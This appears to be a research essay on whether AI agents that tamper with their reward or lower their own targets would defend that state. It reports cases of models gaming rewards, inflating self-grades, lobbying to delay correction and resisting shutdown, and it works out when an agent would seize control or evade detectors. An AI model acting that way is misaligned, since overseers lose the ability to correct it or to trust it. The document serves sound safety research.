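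He uses "reward optimizer" to mean an agent that reliably prefers reward to completing the task when it can have only one. He accepts that such agents are possible. If an agent often thinks about reward while earning it, the reward could strengthen those thoughts, and he believes that some people are like this. He objects to treating reward optimizers as the default.

The alignment researcher Paul Christiano replied in the comments that training selects for behaviour that earns reward. If a system understands the world well, choosing whatever it expects to be rewarded will tend to earn more than trying to complete the task, so he usually expects training to favour that policy over time. Turner had tried to answer this in the essay by arguing that if the robot gets reward only when it clears up rubbish, training selects just as strongly for wanting rubbish cleared up as for wanting reward.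 He also points out that evolution selected for reproductive success without producing animals that pursue it for its own sake.

Christiano thinks the first answer works only if the reward matches the task perfectly in practice, which he considers an extremely strong condition. Whenever people reward something that merely looks like a finished task, a robot that aims at reward has an advantage over one that aims at the task. Another commenter, Steve Byrnes, replied that a robot might come to want to do the task early in training, while the reward still matched it, and then understand its situation well enough to keep training from removing that want. Christiano's argument seems stronger for long training with frequent mismatches, and Byrnes's for an agent that understands its own training early. Neither argument shows that a trained agent would want to change the reward number directly, because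 a robot can learn to please the person with the button without learning to seize the button.

In *2025-era reward hacking does not show that reward is the optimization target*, Turner writes that he now considers reward optimisation more likely than he did in 2022, partly because language models have already read about reward before reinforcement learning begins, so training can strengthen thoughts about it from the start. He still predicts that ordinary training won't spontaneously produce a reward optimiser. He also argues that when current models cheat on tasks, for example by writing a test's expected answers into their code, they are finding unintended solutions rather than trying to raise the reward number for its own sake. One commenter agreed that current models probably wouldn't short-circuit their reward if they could. But the commenter thought that the models do "want" to solve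 the task in a sense closer to what gets rewarded than to what people intended, and that this could become dangerous for similar reasons.

Designers might also create such a motive on purpose. Redwood Research's "spillway" proposal is to train a model to value scoring well on its current task for its own sake, so that any cheating comes from one motive that people can satisfy.

If Turner is right about a particular system, it is unlikely to lower its own target, so the question of what it does afterwards may never come up. But it could still resist correction. Turner includes a footnote from Quintin Pope, who says the robot would probably want control of the button anyway, to stop anyone from using it to change the robot's values.

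## How far would the defence go?

A greenhouse controller that has a reason to defend its satisfaction might lock its settings with one command and stop, or it might keep adding protection until it controlled the power grid. How far it goes depends mostly on how far ahead it plans, how many resources protection takes, and whether trying to get more would endanger what it already has.

### Ten paperclips

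Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence* contains the best-known argument that even a small, finished goal can lead to activity on a huge scale. *Superintelligence 12*, a reading-group summary of part of the book, describes an agent whose only goal is to make ten paperclips. Once it has apparently made them, it can always become a little more certain that there are ten, which it rates as better than stopping.

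Suppose success is worth 1 and the agent is 99% sure after its first count that it has succeeded, so stopping is worth 0.99. A second count, with a chance to fix any mistake, might raise this to 0.999, and a third to 0.9999. If counting has no drawback, the agent never has a reason to stop. If each count subtracts 0.001, the agent makes the second count, which adds 0.009, and skips the third, which would add only 0.0009. Bostrom acknowledges this condition elsewhere, writing that an agent with such a limited goal could seek unlimited resources if doing so had no relevant drawback.

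The legal scholar John Danaher discusses two possible fixes in an essay for the IEET, a think tank on the ethics of technology. Designers could ask for a range, such as 800,000 to 1.5 million paperclips. Bostrom answers that a sensible agent never assigns exactly zero probability to having failed, so it can also doubt that it is within the range. Designers could instead tell the agent to be content once it is 95% sure. Bostrom replies that it might still choose a bizarre way to reach 95%. This reply is weaker because it shows only that the agent could do something extreme, not that it would have any particular reason to. Danaher admits he doesn't know what to make of so many far-fetched possibilities.

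An agent that lowers its own target has less to be uncertain about than the paperclip maker. If the controller's goal is a low stored drive, the controller can look up the number and see that it is zero, though it can't be sure the number will still be zero next month.

### A fortress around the camera

*Advanced Artificial Agents Intervene in the Provision of Reward* (Cohen, Hutter and Osborne, 2022) analyses an agent with this second kind of doubt. Cohen and Hutter explain the argument for general readers in The Conversation's *The danger of advanced artificial intelligence controlling its own feedback*. They imagine a magic box that displays a number between 0 and 1 for how good the world is. A camera reads the number and passes it to the agent as its reward. The set-up is deliberately generous. Cohen explains in a podcast interview, Hear This Idea's *Michael Cohen on Input Tampering in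 Advanced RL Agents*, that it assumes away the problem of measuring how good the world is.

The agent's past rewards have always matched both the number on the box and the number the camera read. To find out which one determines its reward, it can put a piece of paper with a different number in front of the camera. The reward then matches the paper, so from then on the agent tries to keep the camera reading a 1 for ever. It can always use more energy to protect the camera from asteroids, cosmic rays and people. Cohen and Hutter conclude that it would compete with people for all the usable energy on Earth and win.

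The argument needs six assumptions about a sufficiently advanced agent:

- It thinks up explanations of its environment at least as well as a person does.
- It understands the costs and benefits of learning more, and acts rationally on them.
- It has no strong built-in bias towards the explanation its designers intended.
- It can test the explanations without giving up much reward.
- It is possible for an agent to gain that much power.
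- It would beat people in a direct contest.

Critics have mostly disputed the step from the first assumption to the agent's goals, on much the same grounds as Alex Turner. In an online discussion with Cohen, one critic compared the agent to a monk who knows that narcotics would feel better than any meditation and still refuses them.

Cohen replied that the deeper motive doesn't matter if the agent does choose its actions to get reward. He said we can predict what would happen if Edward Snowden tried to enter the White House without knowing why he wanted to. That's true, but the critics doubt that the agent would choose its actions to get reward, and the monk's refusal shows that competence alone doesn't determine whether it would.

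An agent that has deliberately set its own drive to zero has already pursued the number, which largely settles this part of the dispute. The last two assumptions then matter most. The University of Oxford's *Future AI could present a serious danger to humans* also makes the conclusion about energy depend on two assumptions. A controller that can operate only a heater, some vents and its own settings clearly meets neither. A much more capable agent might meet both, but it would also have to find the extra protection worth the effort. More energy may always make the camera slightly safer, but an agent that barely values the improvement won't fight anyone for it.

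### The value of removing the last small risk

Take an agent that earns 1 per step until something ends its satisfaction for good. Let p be the chance of this after each step and γ the discount factor. Its future is worth

1 + γ(1 − p) + γ²(1 − p)² + … = 1 / (1 − γ(1 − p))

Here is what that comes to for a fairly short-sighted agent and a far-sighted one:

| Chance of loss after each step | Value with γ = 0.99 | Value with γ = 0.9999 |
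|---|---|---|
| 1% | 50 | 99 |
| 0.1% | 91 | 909 |
| 0.01% | 99 | 5,000 |
| Zero | 100 | 10,000 |

The short-sighted agent gets most of the benefit from the first precaution. It gains 41 from cutting the risk from 1% to 0.1%, but only about 1 from removing the last 0.01%. The far-sighted agent gains 810 from the first cut and 5,000 from removing the last 0.01%.

At a risk of p = 0.01% per step, the loss comes after 10,000 steps on average. With a discount factor of γ = 0.99, a reward that far away is worth practically nothing, so the agent hardly cares whether it arrives. With γ = 0.9999, the same reward is still worth 37% of an immediate one, and there is a 63% chance that the agent will have lost everything by then. In general, an agent stops caring about a risk once p is much smaller than 1 − γ.

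To remove the last 0.01%, the short-sighted agent would give up a little under 1% of its reward on every step, while the far-sighted agent would give up almost half.

Even so, the far-sighted agent doesn't necessarily keep reducing the risk for ever. Suppose the risk starts at 1% and each tenfold cut requires giving up 5 units of reward once. The short-sighted agent makes two cuts and stops at 0.01%. The far-sighted agent makes six and stops at one in 100 million, because the next cut would add only about 0.9 units. An agent that didn't discount at all would value its future at 1/p, so each cut would be worth more than the one before, and the agent would never stop if each cut still required 5 units.

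Each tenfold cut in risk probably wouldn't take the same amount of resources, though. The first may require only a lock, and the sixth may require control of the electricity supply. Bostrom expects the resources needed to fall as technology matures. A probe that could copy itself would let an agent spread through space after building only one, so even an agent that cared only about a small region might gather distant resources to defend it. He notes that expansion may not be worthwhile for agents without such technology, or for those facing rivals of similar strength.

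Shortening the agent's horizon is therefore an obvious safeguard. Cohen and colleagues discuss it, along with risk aversion and several other approaches, but have concerns about all of them. In The Conversation, Cohen and Hutter suggest that governments might ban agents that use extensive computation to plan over the long term in environments that include people.

### Provoking opposition

Some precautions create new risks for the agent. People might not notice a locked settings menu for years, but they would notice an attempt to take over a power station and try to stop it.

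An online essay about Bostrom's example considers an AI that has to make exactly ten million paperclips every year. It could use all of Earth's resources to recheck this year's count, but people might fight back and defeat it, which would ruin next year's production. The essayist thinks that such a defeat, even if unlikely, is more probable than a mistake that has survived thousands of recounts. A one-off order to fetch milk as soon as possible wouldn't restrain the AI in this way, because after delivering the milk it could spend the rest of time checking without putting a later delivery at risk.

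The agents in the table show how much this restraint depends on patience. Suppose that quietly carrying on gives each agent a 0.1% risk per step. Seizing control would cut the risk to 0.01%, but a failed attempt would leave the agent with nothing. The short-sighted agent values carrying on at 91 and success at 99, so it would try only if it had at least a 92% chance of succeeding. For the far-sighted agent, the values are 909 and 5,000, so a chance of about 18% would be enough.

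If the agent can reduce its risk to 0.01% by hiding, it has much less to gain from a fight. Fighting would then be worth the risk only if the chance of success were above 50%, even if success made the agent completely safe. An agent with a good hiding place may therefore be less aggressive than one that expects to be found, though it would also be harder for people to correct.

One forum author proposed a safeguard that relies on an agent's fear of provoking people. Threatening a superintelligence with punishment won't stop it from taking over its reward, because it could then give itself a reward larger than any punishment. So the author imagines an agent that values a reward of exactly 1 and treats every other number as 0. A gigantic reward is worth nothing to this agent, so it only tries to maximise its chance of getting a 1. It won't take over if people can make a takeover riskier than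 good behaviour.

Suppose people detect 60% of takeovers, wrongly accuse a loyal agent 6% of the time, and give a reward of 0 in both cases and 1 otherwise. A loyal agent then has a 94% chance of getting the 1, and an agent that attempts a takeover has a 40% chance. To protect loyal agents from false accusations, the author suggests rolling a die after each accusation and punishing the agent only on a six. That raises the chances to 99% for loyalty and 90% for a takeover. But if there is also a 10% chance that the owners replace a loyal agent for unrelated reasons, its chance of reward drops to about 89%, slightly below that of a takeover. The author sees this conflict and doesn't think the scheme is safe. A superintelligence might finish its takeover in milliseconds and would probably fool any automatic detector.

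Limiting rewards to 0 and 1 also doesn't limit how many the agent can collect. The agent in the table never gets more than 1 on any step, but with enough patience it would still fight at poor odds.

### Bounded goals as a safety measure

The greenhouse controller differs from these agents in having a target that it can overshoot. Roland Pihlakas, who works on AI safety, argues that designers should build AI systems with many goals of this kind. Each goal would have a target, and the agent's reward would be

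−Σ wᵢ × (targetᵢ − actualᵢ)²

where wᵢ is the weight of goal i. Squaring makes one large gap worse than several small ones. A single gap of 3 counts as 9, while three gaps of 1 count as 3 in total. The agent therefore can't afford to pursue one goal and neglect the rest, and once everything is near its target, it can rest. Pihlakas expects such an agent to be easier to interrupt than one that maximises something without limit.

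Beren Millidge, a researcher in AI and neuroscience, makes a similar case from human drives. Food is rewarding when we are hungry and unpleasant when we are too full, so eating reduces the desire to eat. He suggests putting the same kind of feedback around an AI's other goals, so that the more it achieves of a goal, the less it gains by continuing. He admits that designers would have to tune the feedback carefully. Our own feedback for eating evolved when food was scarcer, which partly explains obesity.

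Suppose the controller has lowered its temperature target to 15 °C, and there is a 10% chance that frost will cool the greenhouse to 13 °C. The expected penalty is 0.1 × 2² = 0.4. Sealing the vents would prevent the cooling but push the humidity 3 points above its own target, for a penalty of 3² = 9, so the controller leaves the vents alone.

With a tolerance of 2 °C on either side of the target, this frost would carry no penalty. But the temperature might still leave the band, and the controller can make that less likely. If the temperature is normally distributed around 15 °C with a standard deviation of 1 °C, it is outside the band about 5% of the time. Insulation that halved the standard deviation would reduce this to about 0.006%.

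One reader raised a more serious objection, about an AI that wants exactly 100 paperclips in a bin and is lazy, so that every thought and action is slightly unpleasant for it. The AI won't build a fortress around the bin itself, but it could rent a server, copy its code there without the laziness, and let the copy build the fortress.

Pihlakas answered that making the copy has drawbacks for the original agent, which is responsible for whatever the copy does, and that the fortress might conflict with the original's other goals. A properly built copy would also stop adding to the walls once another goal became more pressing. This works if the designers have given the agent enough other goals, and the right ones. Pihlakas regards bounded goals as necessary but not sufficient, and accepts that instrumental aims such as saving money or guarding against future risks can still be unbounded. The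 far-sighted agent in the table pursues those aims.

### What if the agent can lower its other targets too?

Only the humidity target stopped the controller from sealing the vents. If the controller can rewrite that target too, it can match the target to whatever the humidity will be with the vents shut. The penalty of 9 then disappears, and sealing the house becomes worthwhile to avoid an expected penalty of 0.4. The controller could do the same with targets for fuel use, noise or the grower's convenience, so competing goals would no longer limit it.

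The same ability also makes most of the defence unnecessary. A controller that can freely change its temperature target doesn't have to prevent a frost, because it can reset the target after one step of penalty. It can't easily replace its write access, so it would have most reason to protect that, and also its power supply, except under the reward formulas for which shutdown doesn't reduce its reward. The controller might therefore ignore the weather almost completely and still try hard to keep the grower out of the settings.

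Pihlakas's limits would still hold for a realistic controller, which judges changes by its present targets and so would count the extra humidity as a penalty of 9. But such a controller wouldn't have deliberately lowered its temperature target, so the limits are least reliable in agents that do lower their own targets.

### The dark room

Psychologists and philosophers have debated a similar question about animals. According to the neuroscientist Karl Friston's free-energy principle, living things act to minimise surprise, roughly the mismatch between what they sense and what they expect to sense. In an objection known as the dark-room problem, critics asked why an animal doesn't then find a dark, silent room and stay there, since nothing in it would ever be surprising.

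The usual answer is that an animal also expects to be fed, warm and active. In the dark room it gets hungrier, so the mismatch grows until it leaves. (Some critics find this too convenient, because a theorist can explain any behaviour by attributing the right expectations to the animal.)

Suppose an animal has a food store of 10 units and a set-point of 10, and uses one unit per step. After five steps in the room, its drive has risen from 0 to 5, and it has a strong reason to look for food. But if it can lower the set-point to match its store at every step, its drive stays at zero until the store is empty and it starves. The usual answer works only for animals that can't lower their own set-points. An agent that can rewrite its targets could make almost any room into a dark room, and would leave only if it also valued its own survival.

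Christov-Moore, Juliani and colleagues (2025) argue in *The Conditions of Physical Embodiment Enable Generalization and Care* that agents with bodies should value survival, and that this leads them to seek control. An agent's body is part of the world, so the world can damage its senses and limbs. Without continual effort, the agent drifts towards states it can't recover from, such as death. To stay within its limits for long, it needs influence over whatever might push it out of them, including things it hasn't foreseen.

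Empowerment measures an agent's capacity to affect which of many future states comes about. If the result of every action is certain, empowerment is the base-2 logarithm of the number of different states the agent can bring about. A controller that can switch its heater on or off and open or close its vents can produce four results, so it has log₂ 4 = 2 bits of empowerment. If the grower disconnects the vents, it has 1 bit, and if he cuts the power, it has none. A controller that sought empowerment would treat both changes as losses, even with a drive of zero.

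How far the defence goes depends heavily on the period over which the agent measures its empowerment. The controller needs only a working heater for the next hour, but over ten years it also needs influence over its fuel supplier, the grower and whoever buys the greenhouse from him. Seeking empowerment over a long period would therefore give an agent with very modest targets many of the same reasons to expand as Cohen and Hutter's agent has.

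Christov-Moore and colleagues are more optimistic. They expect vulnerable agents to avoid drastic steps that they can't undo, and to find that cooperation usually leaves them more options than conflict. They hope that such agents would come to care about others. But in the simulations they cite, agents that could see a partner's needs helped only when those needs were part of their own drive, so care may not develop unless designers build it in. They concede that an agent motivated to persist might resist shutdown or correction, but reply that a powerful agent with no stake in the world could be more dangerous. Even if they are right, a vulnerable agent would still have a reason to resist being switched off.

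## What have experiments with self-satisfying agents shown?

In experiments, learning programs that always have a way to satisfy themselves often use it, and this can ruin their performance at the task. No published experiment appears to have put such a program under threat, so we don't know whether it would defend its satisfaction.

### A button that resets every need

The closest test so far is Metoyer's experiment with the button that resets simulated agents' needs. Each agent moved around a small grid of rooms and saw only a seven-by-seven patch of squares. In one game, it had 640 steps to pick up a key, unlock a door and reach a goal square. The other game replaced the goal square with a ball to pick up and allowed 270 steps. The reward for success was at most 1 and shrank the longer the agent took.

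The agent also received drive-reduction rewards for three needs: to see new views, to pick things up and to open doors. Each need started at 0.5 and grew a little on every step until the right kind of event relieved it. The drive was the sum of the squared needs, so it started at 3 × 0.5² = 0.75. Each need had a set-point of zero, which the agent could not change. A press at the start of a game reduced all the needs to zero and gave the agent a reward of 0.75.

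Because drive-reduction rewards can't add up to more than the starting drive, an agent that never finishes the game gets at most 0.75. Suppose instead that it presses the button once and then takes 17 steps to the goal, which was the median shortest route in the first game. With a discount factor of 0.99, it gets

0.75 + 0.99¹⁷ × 0.975 ≈ 1.57

minus a little for the needs that grow on the way. The best plan is therefore to press the button once or twice and finish the game. Metoyer checked 200 layouts of each game and found a route to success that beat 0.75 on every one.

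The agents didn't learn this plan. Metoyer trained 20 of them in each setting for about two million steps, using a standard learning method called PPO, and counted an agent as having solved the game if it succeeded at least 90% of the time near the end of training. Some runs used a common extra step in PPO that rescales the learning signal in each batch of experience. These are the results for the first game:

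| Growth of each need per step | Rescaling | Solved without the button | Solved with the button | Steps spent pressing it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1/160 | On | 20 of 20 | 1 of 20 | 6% |
| 1/160 | Off | 20 of 20 | 0 of 20 | 10% |
| 1/40 | On | 11 of 20 | 1 of 20 | 27% |
| 1/40 | Off | 20 of 20 | 0 of 20 | 19% |

In total, 71 of 80 agents solved the first game without the button, and 2 of 80 solved it with the button. In the second game, all 20 agents succeeded without the button and none succeeded with it. When the button was available, agents did worse with needs than without them. With rescaling on, 11 of 20 agents solved the first game when they had no needs and were rewarded only for finishing.

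### Satisfied, but neither idle nor purposeful

The agents with the button behaved almost at random. Their median scores on a standard measure of randomness were between 1.84 and 1.94, close to the maximum of 1.95, which an agent gets by picking each of its seven actions equally often. Games usually ran until time was nearly up. The agents picked up the key in 73–92% of games but opened the door in only 14–17%.

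The trained agents were nonetheless satisfied almost all the time. When Metoyer replayed them, their average drive was between 0.018 and 0.043. Their total reward was about 0.7, less than half the reward from the best routes.

These agents achieved almost nothing, but that doesn't show that satisfied agents are harmless. The inertness claim is about an agent that stops because it has nothing left to gain, whereas these agents kept moving and could have doubled their reward. Most of them had never learned the game. All but one of the 80 reached the goal at least once, half of them within about the first 27,000 steps, but mostly by accident. Of the 77 that reached it and later failed, only seven had learned the game to any degree before they got worse.

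Metoyer's untested explanation is that an agent acting at random already presses the button often enough to collect nearly all the reward its needs can provide. These frequent small rewards would then mask the rare reward for finishing.

The experiment was also unlikely to reveal idleness, because the button replaced the game's only do-nothing action and moving carried no penalty. PPO also gives agents a small bonus for varied behaviour, and Metoyer didn't test whether the size of that bonus matters.

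A small penalty for pressing the button was enough to get agents to do the task again. With a penalty of 0.01, three of 20 agents solved the first game, and with 0.1 all 20 did. Metoyer had expected only about three to succeed at 0.1. In a simplified version of the game, a perfect planner gained 0.012 from having the button, so a penalty of 0.1 was far larger than the benefit of pressing it.

That figure should make us careful with calculations, like the one for the greenhouse controller, of how much an ideal agent would give up to protect something. In Metoyer's games, a button worth about 0.01 to an ideal agent kept nearly every real learner from finishing a game worth about 0.8. A learner might also fail to protect something it would benefit from protecting, because it never finds out how.

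The agents perhaps defended their low drive in a weak sense. The growth of the needs was a steady disturbance, and the agents pressed more often when the needs grew faster. With rescaling on, they pressed about once every 16 steps when each need grew by 1/160 per step, and about once every four steps when it grew by 1/40. At both rates, a need that nothing else relieved would have reached about 0.1 between presses. With rescaling off, the agents adjusted their pressing less. Pressing more often as needs grow faster looks like reactive defence, but it may only reflect the greater reward a press brings when the needs have grown more.

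Nothing else in the games threatened the agents' satisfaction. Nobody could disable the button, raise the needs again or switch an agent off, so the agents had no reason to defend their satisfaction in advance.

### How reliable is the result?

Metoyer wrote down predictions before each round of tests and reported how all of them turned out. Of 23 hypotheses, 14 held up. From the third round on, Metoyer recorded a digital fingerprint of each prediction file. Readers can use it to check that the published file matches, but they can't verify when the file was written. The study covered two simple games and one learning method.

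In *Found by Search, Broken by a Shortcut*, Metoyer (2026) removed the doubt about timing by posting the main protocol publicly before the results existed. Another possible weakness was that Metoyer had designed the original needs by hand, so the follow-up used a computer search that tried different sets of needs and kept one that helped agents learn. The selected needs worked well until the agents got a free reset button, which had been absent during the search. The success rate in the first game, averaged over the whole of training, then fell from 0.829 to 0.136, below that of agents with no needs.

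So the collapse doesn't depend on one particular choice of needs. But the follow-up used the same learning method, and again nothing threatened the agents' access to the button.

### Language models that grade themselves

Africa and Ting trained their self-grading models, Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B, to summarise news stories, judge whether film reviews were positive or negative, and do single-digit arithmetic. Each model went through 500 rounds of training on each task under three conditions: with the reward set by an outside measure, with a self-grade that had no effect on the reward, and with the self-grade as the reward. The main strength of the design is that the last two conditions used the same prompts, so any difference between them must come from whether the grade set the reward. When it did, grades were most inflated for Llama's summaries, which had a reward near 0.95 and a quality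 near 0.05. Grades for film reviews were inflated by only about 0.2, perhaps because it is clearer when an answer is right.

Mistral inflated its grades too, but still got about 75% of its sums right. Africa and Ting suggest that capable models may treat the task and the tampering as two sources of reward that add up. But a correct sum earned nothing in this condition, which is hard to reconcile with their explanation. A simpler possibility is that Mistral could already do single-digit arithmetic and that nothing in the training pushed it to stop. Either way, an agent that has taken control of its reward doesn't necessarily abandon its task.

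The experiment says little about what a model would do to keep its high grades. Africa and Ting prove that tampering is the best choice in a simple model of the situation, and the proof shows why. Suppose tampering pays 1 and honest work pays at most 0.2. An agent that works honestly for one step and tampers ever after gets at most

0.2 + γ / (1 − γ)

An agent that tampers from the start gets 1 / (1 − γ), which is 0.8 more for any γ. The proof assumes that the agent can tamper in every situation, however it has behaved before, so its access is guaranteed and it has nothing to protect. The real models were in the same position, because they wrote their own grade in every round and nobody threatened to take over the grading.

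Alex Turner's objection applies here too, since training that makes high grades more likely doesn't show that the models wanted reward. Africa and Ting warn that models of this size may be a poor guide to larger ones. A model that understood its situation might inflate its grades even when they didn't affect its reward, for example to influence whether people deploy it.

### Planners that protect their goals

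In an older set of simulations, agents did take steps to protect their goals. In *Corrigibility with Utility Preservation*, Holtman (2020) simulated an agent that ran a car factory. It received a reward of 2 for each petrol car and 1 for each electric car. After six steps, people would press a button that changed the reward for a petrol car to −2. The agent could make slightly fewer cars and use the difference to lobby for the button to be pressed later.

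The agent lobbied to delay the button press whenever it had any influence. With little influence, it gained one more step of petrol-car production, and with enough, it delayed the press for the factory's whole life. It also gave up one car at step 3 to prevent a process from disabling its electric-car line at step 10. In this report's terms, both behaviours are anticipatory defence.

Holtman then added a correction that compensated the agent for whatever it would lose when people pressed the button. The lobbying stopped, but the agent still wouldn't rewrite its reward function in any way that could change what it built. It was indifferent to raising the reward for electric cars from 1 to 1.5, because it would go on building petrol cars either way. It refused to raise the reward to 2 or more, because it might then build electric cars, which were worth less under its current reward function.

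However, the agent could be bribed. When a visitor offered it free petrol cars in return for removing the correction, it turned down four cars but accepted six, then went back to lobbying. Holtman tried a penalty of 10,000 for any change to the reward function. The agent then required about 5,000 more cars before it would accept, as expected when each car is worth 2. Holtman warned that in a richer world, such a large penalty could make an agent devote a lot of resources to protecting its reward function, even from giant meteorites.

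These simulations are much closer to calculations than to observations. The agent knew exactly how its world worked and searched every possible future, so it had nothing to learn. All the simulations together ran in under two seconds on one processor core. They confirm that an agent that judges the future by its present goal will protect that goal, as theoretical models of self-modification predict. But the agent hadn't made itself satisfied, and the simulations don't show whether a trained system would plan this way.

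### Tampering and shutdown in current language models

Researchers have found that current language models sometimes game their rewards and sometimes resist being shut down. They have mostly studied the two separately.

Çağatan and Zhao (2026) did both in *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents*, but in different games. In a text version of a well-known gridworld, a model is supposed to water tomatoes but can also make every tomato look watered. Several models scored far higher on how watered the tomatoes looked than on how much watering they had done, which suggests that they used the shortcut.

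Another game contains a square where the agent may be interrupted. One model walked into it, and an observer who saw only its behaviour could have concluded that it accepted shutdown. Its written reasoning showed that it had mistaken the square for an object to collect. None of the models had a faked result to protect when the interruption came.

The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) describes work linking models' learned cheating on coding tasks to wider misbehaviour, including pretended alignment and sabotage. This is worrying, but it doesn't show that models have a motive to hide or protect a particular piece of tampering. A model could sabotage its overseers' work without having a motive to stop them from repairing its reward.

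The evidence on shutdown bears more directly on the inertness claim. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* discusses experiments in which researchers gave models a list of maths problems and warned them partway through that asking for another problem would lead to shutdown. Some of the most capable models usually found a way to keep working. Clearer instructions removed most of this resistance, though the effect varied between models.

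Google DeepMind's *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity?* examined why models resisted shutdown and reports that one model's reasoning showed a misguided attempt to finish what it took to be its main task. The resistance disappeared when the prompt made clear that complying with shutdown came first.

If models resist because their task is unfinished, a model that has finished, or has persuaded itself that it has, should have much less reason to resist. That would favour the inertness claim, at least for models of this kind. But in the maths experiments, the warning came while the models still had problems to solve, and nobody appears to have compared this with a warning given after they had finished.

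Pressure to finish a task does not seem to explain everything either. Fortune's *AI models will secretly scheme to protect other AI models* (2026) describes tests in which sabotage for self-preservation almost vanished once the prompts no longer emphasized the model's goals. Other researchers used prompts without that emphasis and still found models interfering with the shutdown of other models.

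### The missing experiment

A direct test would let an agent lower its own target, then threaten that change and measure what the agent would give up to keep it. The test could use the greenhouse. Researchers would first train agents to heat the house to 20 °C and check that they did it reliably. Otherwise they might repeat Metoyer's result, in which most agents had never learned the task they were supposed to have abandoned. The researchers would then give the agents access to the settings and start the main experiment once the agents had lowered the target to 15 °C and their drive was zero.

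Five steps before each threat, the agent would get a warning and a chance to buy a lock that prevents the threat. Buying the lock would count as anticipatory defence. The agent would also need an action that does nothing and a penalty of, say, 0.01 for every other action, so that it would have a reason to stay idle when it had nothing to gain.

The threats would be shutdown, permanent retargeting and a one-step disturbance, as in the earlier comparison of reward formulas. Suppose the lock costs 0.5 and the discount factor is 0.99. The losses worked out there then shrink by a factor of 0.99⁵, or about 0.95, because the event is five steps away. An ideal agent would behave as follows:

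| Threat | Drive reduction | Standing penalty | Standing bonus |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shutdown | Loses 0, no lock | Loses 0, no lock | Loses 95, buys the lock |
| Permanent retargeting | Loses 0.95, buys the lock | Loses 95, buys the lock | Loses 95, buys the lock |
| One-step disturbance | Loses 0.01, no lock | Loses 0.95, buys the lock | Loses 0.95, buys the lock |

With a discount factor of 0.5, none of these losses would exceed about 0.06 at the time of the warning, so no ideal agent would buy a lock. Each formula produces a different pattern, and researchers could check whether trained agents followed it. If agents stayed idle in every case, even with a standing bonus and a long horizon, that would be strong evidence for the inertness claim, provided they had shown elsewhere that they could learn to use the lock.

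The experiment would also need one comparison group of agents that had heated the house to 20 °C and another of agents whose target the researchers had lowered. All three groups start with a drive of zero, so an ideal agent would lose the same amount in each. If the agents that had heated the house bought as many locks, the defence would have nothing to do with self-satisfaction. If the agents that had lowered their own target bought more, learning to change the settings had probably also taught them to guard the settings.

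Training usually consists of many short games. If the program treats the ordinary end of a game like a shutdown, the agent learns that its future is short even if it is never shut down. It would then lose much less of a standing bonus by being shut down than the table suggests. The agents would also have to experience shutdowns during training, with and without the lock, to learn what the lock is for.

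These experiments would not need an especially large number of training runs. Three threats and a condition with no threat, two discount factors, three reward formulas and three groups make 72 combinations, so training 20 agents in each would take 1,440 runs. Metoyer used 1,560 just to search for a good set of needs and check the finalists.

A version for language models could give them a task with a pass mark they could edit. Some models would pass honestly, some would lower the mark, and some would still be working when the researchers announced a shutdown or said they were about to restore the original mark. If resistance comes only from unfinished work, the models that had passed should accept shutdown, whether or not they had lowered the mark. Restoring the mark is a harder test, because the models that had lowered it would have unfinished work again. Researchers could see whether those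 models hid the edit or tried to stop its reversal, and whether they did so more often than models that had started with the lower mark. They would also have to check whether the models knew they were being tested, since, as Africa and Ting point out, the most advanced models are getting better at recognizing tests.

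## Do animals and people defend a lowered or directly satisfied need?

Hibernating mammals defend a lowered body temperature, mostly by producing heat once something has cooled them. Rats and people who can stimulate their own brain's reward system keep seeking more stimulation and may neglect other needs, but they often don't seem satisfied. The hibernators roughly resemble the greenhouse controller that lowers its target, while the self-stimulating rats roughly resemble a controller that overwrites its reward. There is little evidence about whether any of them would act in advance against a threat to take away the lower target or the stimulation.

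### Hibernating marmots

A mammal normally produces more heat when it is cold, so it couldn't hibernate if its temperature set-point stayed near 37 °C. In 1977 Florant and Heller investigated what happens to the set-point in marmots, which are large ground squirrels. The Open University's *Animals at the extremes* describes how they used a water-filled tube to cool the hypothalamus, the region at the base of the brain that regulates temperature, and measured how much heat the whole animal produced.

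An awake marmot began to produce extra heat when its hypothalamus cooled below 36.5 °C, and it produced more as the temperature fell further. A hibernating marmot in a room at 5 °C did the same, but only when its hypothalamus cooled below about 7 °C.

The marmots' response to hypothalamic cooling is better evidence of a target than a steady body temperature would be. A greenhouse with a stove that burns at a constant rate also settles at a steady temperature, and returns to it after someone briefly opens the door, although nothing in it measures or compares temperatures. Cooling the hypothalamus is like holding an ice pack against a thermometer in the greenhouse. The stove would burn as before, but a controller with a target would turn up the heat, as the marmots did.

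The hibernating marmot's defence was much weaker in absolute terms. Cooling raised heat production about fourfold in both the awake and the hibernating marmot, but the hibernating one produced about a tenth as much heat, so its increase was also about a tenth as large. *Turn it off and on again* (2022), a review of torpor research, describes hibernating marmots as apparently reducing both the target and the gain, which is the strength of the response to a given gap.

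Hibernating marmots also defend their temperature even when they have no tube in the brain. The Open University's *Hibernators as eutherms* reports measurements in which their body temperature stayed between 4.1 and 4.7 °C. They produced almost three times as much heat in air at 0.9 °C as in air at 2.6 °C.

The set-point falls gradually as a marmot enters hibernation. In one marmot, cooling the hypothalamus early in this process triggered extra heat production, but the same cooling half an hour later had no effect. Another marmot entered hibernation less smoothly, producing bursts of heat whenever its brain temperature dropped below the falling set-point. So an animal moving toward a lower target may defend the levels in between. Physiologists call this controlled shifting of a set-point rheostasis, and according to *rheostasis revisited* (2025), nobody yet knows how it works.

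All of these responses are reactive. Experiments on dormice come closer to anticipatory defence. Researchers cooled the feet of hibernating dormice by pumping cold liquid through small boots. The animals produced more heat even though their brain and deep-body temperatures hadn't changed, so the extra heat could prevent a later drop in temperature. But the dormice may just have been reacting to cold feet, and in any case the cold had already reached their skin.

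Marmots fatten up and retreat to burrows before hibernating, while their set-point is still high. They are preparing for winter rather than protecting a target they have already lowered and satisfied.

The marmot's defence of 7 °C also has an evolutionary explanation, since natural selection favoured animals that produced heat before their brains froze. The marmot's response is therefore weak evidence about whether an agent would defend a target whose only advantage is that it is easy to meet.

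Not every hibernator defends its lower temperature, either. Richter, Williams and colleagues note in *Thermogenic capacity at subzero temperatures* that most small hibernators let their bodies get about as cold as their surroundings. Arctic species are an exception because they have to stay much warmer than the air around them. When researchers cooled the hypothalamus of a hibernating eastern chipmunk in steps from about 4.2 °C, the animal didn't respond until about 2.1 °C, when it woke up completely.

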